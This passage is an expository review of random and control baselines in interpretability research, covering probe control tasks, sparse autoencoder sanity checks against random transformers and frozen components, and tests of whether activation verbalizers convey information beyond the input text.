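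Another objection is that the control task is unlike language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task always gives it the same label. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that the best possible model of such a task is a pure memorizer. That is fair, but it is also why the task measures memorization. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead measures how compactly the labels can be described given the activations, which does not require tuning the probe for selectivity.

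### Controls on probes of large language models

Researchers now adapt the control to the shortcut they suspect a probe is using. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B to separate internal states that lead to success on a question from those that lead to failure. Success is more common at some positions in the text, so a probe might detect only the position. One control therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position. The real probes beat this control in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.284 for Llama and 0.263 for Qwen on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

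A simpler control shuffles the labels of all the examples. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) did this for 13 language models, with probes that sort the evidence given to a model into three kinds. Accuracy fell from between 69% and 91% to about 33%, which is chance. Shuffling can expose a leak between the training and test data, but it can't detect memorization, because even a probe that had memorized the shuffled labels would score near chance on new examples. Hewitt and Liang's control can detect a probe that memorizes words, because a word such as "walk" keeps its random label in new sentences.

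The original control is unnecessary when memorizing words cannot help a probe. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) studied how language models count the letters in a word, and tested its probes only on words absent from the probes' training data. A probe might also succeed because the property is obvious from the text. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) checked for this by training a classifier on short strings of characters from the input, without the language model's activations.

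None of these controls replaces a comparison with a random network. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a simple probe of a BERT model with entirely random weights still predicted the sentiment of 300 film reviews better than chance, because a random network can pass along enough information about the words. When the paper compared probes of trained networks with probes of random ones, some apparent discoveries disappeared and others shrank considerably.

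### Present in the activations, or used by the model

Replacing attention weights with equal or shuffled ones tests whether a model's output depends on the weights shown in the heatmap. A control task tests whether a probe's accuracy comes from the probe's own learning rather than from information in the model's representations. A probe can pass this control even if the model never uses the property it detects. For instance, a classifier's activations might record whether a photograph was taken indoors, and a selective probe could read this accurately even if the output layer gives that information a weight of zero.

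Researchers have to intervene on the model to find out whether it uses the property. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes one way to do this, amnesic probing, which removes the information about a property from the activations and measures the effect on the model's behaviour. If the behaviour doesn't change, the model might not use the property, or some of the information might have survived. Suppose two activations, a₁ and a₂, both encode the property and the model uses whichever is larger. Deleting a₁ doesn't change the behaviour, even though the model depends completely on the property. *Refit the Probe* (2026) therefore argues that deleting a single direction in the activations does not test whether a model needs the information a probe found there. Training a new probe after the deletion would show that a₂ still holds the information.

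## Random controls for sparse autoencoders and other accounts of language models

Unlike probes, sparse autoencoders (SAEs) don't need researchers to name and label a property in advance. An SAE is a small network that researchers train to rewrite a language model's activations as a combination of a few units, called latents, from a dictionary of tens of thousands. They work out what each latent stands for after training. Nobody has a list of the features a language model uses, so SAEs are hard to judge for the same reason as saliency maps.

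### Rewriting activations as a few latents

SAEs are based on the superposition hypothesis, the idea that a model can represent more features than its activations have numbers. It does this by giving each feature its own direction and using only a few features at a time. If x is the list of activations at one token, the SAE's encoder computes a list of latents z, and its decoder tries to rebuild x from them:

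z = f(W(enc) x + b(enc))

x̂ = W(dec) z + b(dec)

The function f sets most latents to zero. Each column of W(dec) is the direction of one latent, and zⱼ is how strongly latent j is active. The basic version of training minimizes the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σⱼ |zⱼ|

The first term penalizes errors in the rebuilt activations, and the second penalizes using many latents. For example, let x be (3, 4) and let the dictionary contain the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The SAE can write x as 3 times the first direction plus 4 times the second, or as 5 times the third. Both reconstructions are exact, but their penalties are 7λ and 5λ, so training favours the third direction. Neither term measures whether the language model uses that direction.

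Newer designs limit the number of active latents in other ways. TopK keeps the k largest latents at each token, BatchTopK keeps the largest across a batch of tokens, and JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent. Matryoshka SAEs arrange their latents in a hierarchy.

Researchers commonly use four scores to judge whether an SAE has found real features.

| Score | What it measures | Score without any information |
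|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | How much of the variation in the activations the SAE reproduces | 0 |
| Automatic description | Whether a language model can predict when a latent is active from a written description of it | 0.5 |
| Sparse probing | Whether one latent, or a few, can detect a concept such as positive sentiment | 0.5 |
| Causal editing | Whether swapping latents changes one fact and leaves others alone | No fixed value |

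Explained variance is 1 minus the ratio of the average squared error, ‖x − x̂‖², to the total variance of the activations, where x is an activation and x̂ is its reconstruction. In a causal editing test, researchers might replace some of the latents for "Paris" with their values for "Tokyo". A good edit changes the model's answer for the country Paris is in to Japan but leaves its answer for the language spoken there as French. The score averages success at changing the country and success at preserving the language.

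Descriptions and probes use only the latents' activity, which the encoder computes. Reconstruction and editing also depend on the decoder's directions. This difference matters when researchers randomize only the encoder or only the decoder.

### Transformers that have learned nothing

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the idea of the parameter randomization test to SAEs. They trained SAEs on Pythia language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, using five versions of each model:

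- the trained model
- a model with random weights that have the same mean and variance as the trained ones
- the same, but with the trained word embeddings kept
- the model as it was before training began
- the trained model with fresh random numbers in place of each token's embedding, so that a word looks different every time it occurs

The last version is a control for which descriptions should fail. For each SAE, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters described 100 latents. It then used each description to judge whether marked tokens in a passage activated the latent. The random models scored far closer to the trained model than to the control, and reconstruction was also broadly similar.

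A random transformer still gives a word the same embedding every time, so a latent can respond to a single word, which makes it easy to describe accurately. Heap and colleagues also show why random weights need not destroy the sparse structure that an SAE is designed to find. If the activations are a sparse combination of features, x = Dz, then multiplying them by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z, which changes the features' directions but leaves the combination just as sparse. In some of their small experiments, passing data through a random network even made it look sparser.

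To test whether the latents differed in kind, they used entropy to measure how widely each latent's activity was spread over the vocabulary. A latent that responds to one token has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to four tokens has an entropy of 1.39. In the trained models, entropy rose in the later layers, as one would expect if those layers represent more abstract features. In the random models, it tended to stay low. The description scores did not reflect this difference between the trained and random models' latents.

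A correct description of a latent in a random transformer should get a high score, by the same reasoning as in Yona and Greenfeld's objection about handwritten digits. But it is a mistake to treat that score as evidence that the model learned the feature.

The paper's first version, *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, suggested that SAEs provide limited insight into what a model has learned to compute. The later version, which appeared at ICLR 2026, limits the finding to "many settings", attributes it to shortcomings in the scores, and states that the results do not imply that SAEs fail to learn meaningful features. The entropy measurements support this narrower claim better than the original one.

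A commenter in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE = dead salmon news?* reports that other researchers accepted the results but thought the automatic description software partly explained them. The commenter was also not very surprised that SAEs learn features of the data rather than of the model.

Some methods do give different results for random and trained models. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looks for features in a transformer's raw activations, without training an SAE. None of the 175 features reached the paper's threshold of 0.75 in random versions of Qwen 3.5-4B and Gemma 3-4B, and 11 did in a random Mistral 7B. The random models' average scores were between 0.60 and 0.68, compared with 0.76 to 0.84 for the trained ones. The paper attributes the random models' excess over 0.5 to similarities between word embeddings that remain despite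 the random weights. It used only one random seed, so it cannot show how much the counts vary between seeds.

### Planted features and good reconstructions

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) first tested SAEs on artificial activations whose true features they knew. They drew 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and made each activation by adding about 20 of them in varying amounts. Each SAE had 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active at a time, so its settings matched the data.

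In one experiment where all the features were equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained roughly 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the 3,200 features. Only 3 had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any BatchTopK latent. With 3,200 directions available in 100 dimensions, many combinations of wrong directions add up to nearly the right vector, just as (0.6, 0.8) can be written as 0.6 × (1, 0) + 0.8 × (0, 1). TopK recovered 99.9% of the features, which Korznikov and colleagues attribute to its strict limit on the number of active latents.

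In the second experiment, some features were thousands of times more common than others, which is closer to what researchers find in real models. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three only 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

The percentages are low partly because each feature counts equally, however often it occurs. With the frequencies that Korznikov and colleagues chose, the most common 7% of features account for about half of all feature occurrences, and the most common 9% for about 59%. An SAE that finds only these features captures much of what is in the data, but it doesn't help a researcher looking for a rare one. This explanation does not apply to the first experiment, where no feature was rare.

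The artificial features also occurred independently of each other, unlike those in real text. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) provide a larger artificial dataset with correlated features, some of which belong to a hierarchy. They see it as a minimum test, because an SAE that fails when the superposition hypothesis is true by design is unlikely to work on a real language model. Korznikov and colleagues ran the same four designs on it, each with 20 and with 100 active latents. In the table, similarity is the cosine similarity between each true feature and its best-matching latent, averaged over the true features.

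| Design | Explained variance (20 active) | Explained variance (100 active) | Similarity (20 active) | Similarity (100 active) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.897 | 0.947 | 0.644 | 0.825 |
| JumpReLU | 0.844 | 0.889 | 0.441 | 0.499 |
| BatchTopK | 0.799 | 0.891 | 0.322 | 0.489 |
| Matryoshka | 0.773 | 0.840 | 0.309 | 0.375 |

Korznikov and colleagues take this to confirm that good reconstruction does not guarantee that an SAE has found the features. The absolute values support this, since a Matryoshka SAE explained 84% of the variance with an average similarity of only 0.375. But among these eight SAEs, the ones with better reconstruction nearly always had better features too (rank correlation 0.98). Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found an exception in Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose their latents more flexibly. These improved reconstruction by exploiting noise from overlapping features,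 without learning the true features.

### Autoencoders with frozen parts

For real language models, Korznikov and colleagues left the model as it was and made part of the SAE random. They used three controls:

1. The frozen decoder has random directions that never change, while the encoder learns as usual.
2. The soft-frozen decoder also starts with random directions, but training can move them as long as each keeps a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point.
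3. The frozen encoder has random weights, so chance largely determines which texts activate each latent. Only the activation thresholds and the decoder learn.

If the four scores measure what an SAE has learned, a fully trained SAE should clearly beat all three controls. The paper's summary reports that the controls matched it, scoring 0.87 against the trained SAE's 0.90 for automatic description, 0.69 against 0.72 for sparse probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing. The table gives fuller results, averaged over three seeds, for BatchTopK SAEs with 160 active latents, trained on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B.

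| SAE | Explained variance | Probing with one latent | Probing with five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

No single control matches the trained SAE on every score. The probing score of 0.69 comes from the frozen decoder, which is much worse at editing, and the editing score of 0.73 comes from the soft-frozen decoder, which is worse at probing. Choosing the best of the three controls separately for each score makes them look stronger as a group than any one of them is.

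The trained SAE reconstructs activations better than the strictest controls do. With the JumpReLU design, the frozen decoder explains 58% of the variance and the frozen encoder 60%, compared with 85% after full training. Korznikov and colleagues compared trained and frozen SAEs in 30 combinations of design, control and model layer. The trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 for explained variance, in 21 for probing with one latent and in 20 for editing. The remaining comparisons had only three seeds each, so they are weak evidence that the SAEs are equally good. "Match" is therefore too strong a word for most of the results, although several of the gaps are surprisingly small.

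The frozen decoder's probing score is also less surprising than it looks, because probing uses only the latents' activity and this control's encoder can still learn. The frozen encoder is therefore the more relevant control. It scores 0.638, and guessing scores 0.5, so it keeps about 62% of the trained SAE's advantage over guessing. That is still a lot for latents with random weights. Korznikov and colleagues offer the plausible explanation that, in a dictionary of 73,728 latents, some will match almost any concept by chance, and the test picks the latent that best separates examples with the concept from examples without it.

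The same distinction applies to the descriptions. In the main results, the SAE with a soft-frozen decoder scored 0.88, close to the trained SAE's 0.90, but its encoder was also trained. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of the latents scored above 0.7. These scores come from a single run with 200 latents per SAE.

The soft-frozen decoder comes closest to the trained SAE in reconstruction and editing, but it isn't wholly random. Suppose a latent starts in a random direction u, and d is a useful direction perpendicular to u. Training can move the latent to

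v = 0.8u + 0.6d

This has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with u, as the rule requires, and 0.6 with d. Gemma's activations have 2,304 dimensions, where the cosine between two random directions is typically about 0.02 in absolute value, so a latent can learn a lot and still obey the rule. Several latents together can match d more closely. If ten equally active latents contain the same d, their learned parts add up to 6, while their unrelated random parts add up to only about 2.5, so the sum has a cosine of 0.92 with d.

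Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any latent's random starting direction having a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with a given feature is practically zero. A single latent is therefore unlikely to point almost exactly at the feature, but one could still have a cosine similarity of 0.6 with it, or a group of latents could represent it jointly. On the second possibility, they reply that researchers usually label and edit latents one at a time, and a feature that exists only in a group would not justify doing so. They add that even with five latents, the trained SAE leads the best control in probing by only 3% to 8%.

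They also tried stricter limits on the decoder, which answers part of the objection.

| Minimum similarity to random start | Largest possible similarity to a perpendicular direction | Explained variance | Probing with one latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |

The editing score falls by less than 0.05 when the room for learning is halved, so it does not depend much on how closely single latents can match a learned direction. But it falls to about 0.55 when the decoder is completely frozen, so even a small learned component seems to help.

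The editing score is hard to interpret on some models. On Llama 3 8B, one of the JumpReLU controls explained none of the variance and did no better than guessing in the probing test, yet it scored 0.485 for editing, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained SAE. A useless SAE can presumably score close to 0.5 because an edit that does nothing leaves every other fact unchanged. The trained SAE hardly beats this broken control, so a similar editing score on this model is weak evidence that a control is good.

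Like the study of random transformers, this paper now makes a narrower claim than it did at first. An earlier abstract concluded that SAEs "in their current state do not reliably decompose models' internal mechanisms". The ICML 2026 version concludes that the evaluation scores cannot show that an SAE has learned meaningful features. The results support the second conclusion for description, probing and editing. They support the first less well, because a score that cannot distinguish good SAEs from bad ones cannot show that the trained SAEs are bad. The best evidence for the first conclusion comes from the artificial data, although TopK sometimes succeeded there.

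Korznikov and colleagues recommend that anyone proposing a new SAE design train all three controls with the same data and settings, use several seeds if possible, and report the gap for each score instead of a single pass or fail.

### New seeds, snapshots and paraphrases

If an SAE finds features that are really in the model, retraining it with a different random seed should find them again. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) trained an SAE with only 15 latents five times and matched the latents between each pair of runs. On average, 93.3% of the matched latents had a cosine similarity above 0.7. The paper contrasts this with the roughly 30% that Paulo and Belrose reported for large SAEs.

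A frozen decoder would fail this check because two sets of random directions have almost nothing in common. But passing it does not show that the language model uses a feature, and an SAE that fails may still have found something. The title of *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) suggests that individual latents can vary between seeds while the space they span as a group stays much the same.

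*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses partly trained SAEs as a milder control than random ones. It saves snapshots of several SAEs during training and scores each snapshot with SAEBench, a standard collection of tests. A useful score should generally improve as an SAE learns, but the paper found that some got worse.

In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested whether latents stay active when a text is reworded without changing its meaning. This is similar to the input invariance test for saliency maps. They trained TopK SAEs on GPT-2 and measured how often latents active on a text were also active on a paraphrase of it.

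For rare latents, the average fell from 0.645 to 0.497 as the number of active latents rose from 32 to 128, while reconstruction improved. Many rare latents are barely in the top k, so a slight change in wording can move a competing latent above them. Of the active latents closest to the cutoff, 94.1% became inactive on the paraphrase, compared with 0.6% of those furthest above it. Adding a training objective that keeps active latents ranked above their competitors raised the figure for rare latents by 8.83 percentage points, with little effect on reconstruction.

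Huang and colleagues point out that some rare latents may represent particular words or grammar, and these latents should become inactive when a paraphrase removes that wording or grammar. A latent that is always active would also pass a test of stability under paraphrasing, so the test needs to be combined with a check that the latent responds to something specific.

### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found places in its brain where activity seemed to predict the emotional situations. The researchers left out a correction for testing many places at once, to show what could happen without it.

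*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that explanations of neural networks need similar protection. Its authors call it a "dead salmon" when a full analysis returns an explanation of a system known to contain nothing relevant. They say this can happen with saliency maps, probes, SAEs and methods that search for circuits, the small parts of a network thought to carry out a task.

Correcting for many tests removes only results that are due to chance. In the frozen encoder, for instance, a latent with random weights reaches a probing score of 0.638. No correction would lower this to the chance level of 0.5, because the latent does carry some information about the concept. Testing whether the trained SAE does better therefore requires comparing it with a random system rather than with chance.

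The paper lists several random controls, which suit different claims. Randomizing every weight tests whether a result depends on training, and randomizing one block tests whether it depends on what that block learned. A random rotation of the activations preserves everything a linear probe could use but mixes up the individual units, so it can test claims about single neurons. A partly trained model can show when a result first appears. Several of these controls need no retraining and take little compute, even for large models.

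The authors nevertheless call comparison with random networks a low bar. Their deeper concern is that several incompatible explanations can fit the same model equally well. They treat an explanation e as a simplified model that should give the same answers as the network to some set of questions, such as what the network would output if a given unit were switched off. Its error is the average, over those questions q, of

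D(network's answer to q, answer predicted by e)

where D measures how far apart the two answers are. The explanation is identifiable if only one candidate has the lowest error.

For example, suppose that components A and B both detect a spelling mistake, and the network flags a mistake if either of them does. If a researcher removes everything except A, the network still works, which suggests that A is the mechanism. The same test with B suggests that B is the mechanism. A random network would contain neither component, so both explanations would beat the random control. To find out that either component is enough, the researcher has to remove A alone, B alone and then both.

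Against the view that better methods will solve these problems without new statistics, the authors argue that many of the improvements so far, such as limits on a probe's capacity, are statistical controls that researchers introduced case by case. They want papers that claim to have found a mechanism to report a random control, the uncertainty in the result and any other explanations that fit. They do not ask for this in exploratory work, which is meant to generate hypotheses, or in studies of what people understand. The proposal seems reasonable, though a random control helps only if it matches the claim. For example, a fully random transformer cannot show whether a feature is specific to one layer.

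### Descriptions that may only repeat the input

Some recent methods use a second language model to describe in words the activations of the model under study. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested whether these descriptions contain anything that isn't already available from the input text. They call the model under study the target and the model describing it the verbalizer.

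They examined two methods. Patchscopes inserts one token's activation into the verbalizer while it processes a prompt. LIT inserts a whole layer's activations and trains the verbalizer to answer questions about them. In a typical test, the target model processes text about the United States, and the verbalizer must use the activations to name the country's currency.

Li and colleagues added a control that gets the question and the original text but no activations. It plays the same role as the edge detector in the tests of saliency maps. The table gives the average accuracy over six kinds of question, with one model used as both target and verbalizer.

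| Model | LIT | Patchscopes | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.68 |

Neither method beat the control on average, but the verbalizer may still use the target's knowledge. The two models are identical and encode the same facts, so the test cannot show which one a correct answer came from.

A second experiment showed how a verbalizer could succeed without reading the target model's knowledge. Li and colleagues trained a separate model to reconstruct the input text from the activations at layer 15, then gave only the reconstructed text to an ordinary Llama model. The Llama model's accuracy also averaged 0.64. The activations therefore contain enough of the text for the verbalizer to identify the question's subject and then answer from its own knowledge.

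To separate the two sources, they trained target models on biographies of invented people, which the verbalizer had never seen. In one version, the people's names fitted their other details, such as their country. A second version shuffled the details among the people, and a third used made-up names and details. The table gives the accuracy for each person's country with Llama.

| Biographies | Text only | Patchscopes | LIT |
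|---|---|---|---|
| Details fit the names | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.72 |
| Details shuffled | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Everything made up | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

LIT did well only when a name was a good clue to the country. When the details were shuffled, the verbalizers' answers agreed better with the original biographies than with the ones the target had learned. The verbalizers seem to have relied on their own associations with the names.

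The scores may also be low because the target can have learned a fact that its activations do not show when the verbalizer reads them. In a further experiment with made-up people, a linear probe of the activations was right only 18% to 38% of the time, even though each question had at most ten possible answers. LIT, whose verbalizer had by then been trained on biographies of the same kind, was right 15% to 33% of the time. A verbalizer cannot report what the activations do not contain, so some of the failures may not be due to the verbalizer.

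The reverse experiment avoids this problem. Li and colleagues taught the made-up biographies to the verbalizer but not to the target. A faithful description of the target's activations could not have included biographical details the target had never learned, yet LIT gave the "correct" answer 12% to 45% of the time, though some of these answers could be lucky guesses.

All these experiments used models with about 8 billion parameters, mostly on questions with short answers, so larger verbalizers may behave differently. Li and colleagues suggest testing with questions that the target and the verbalizer answer differently when they read the same text. If the verbalizer switches to the target's answer after receiving the target's activations, the switch is evidence that the description reflects the target.
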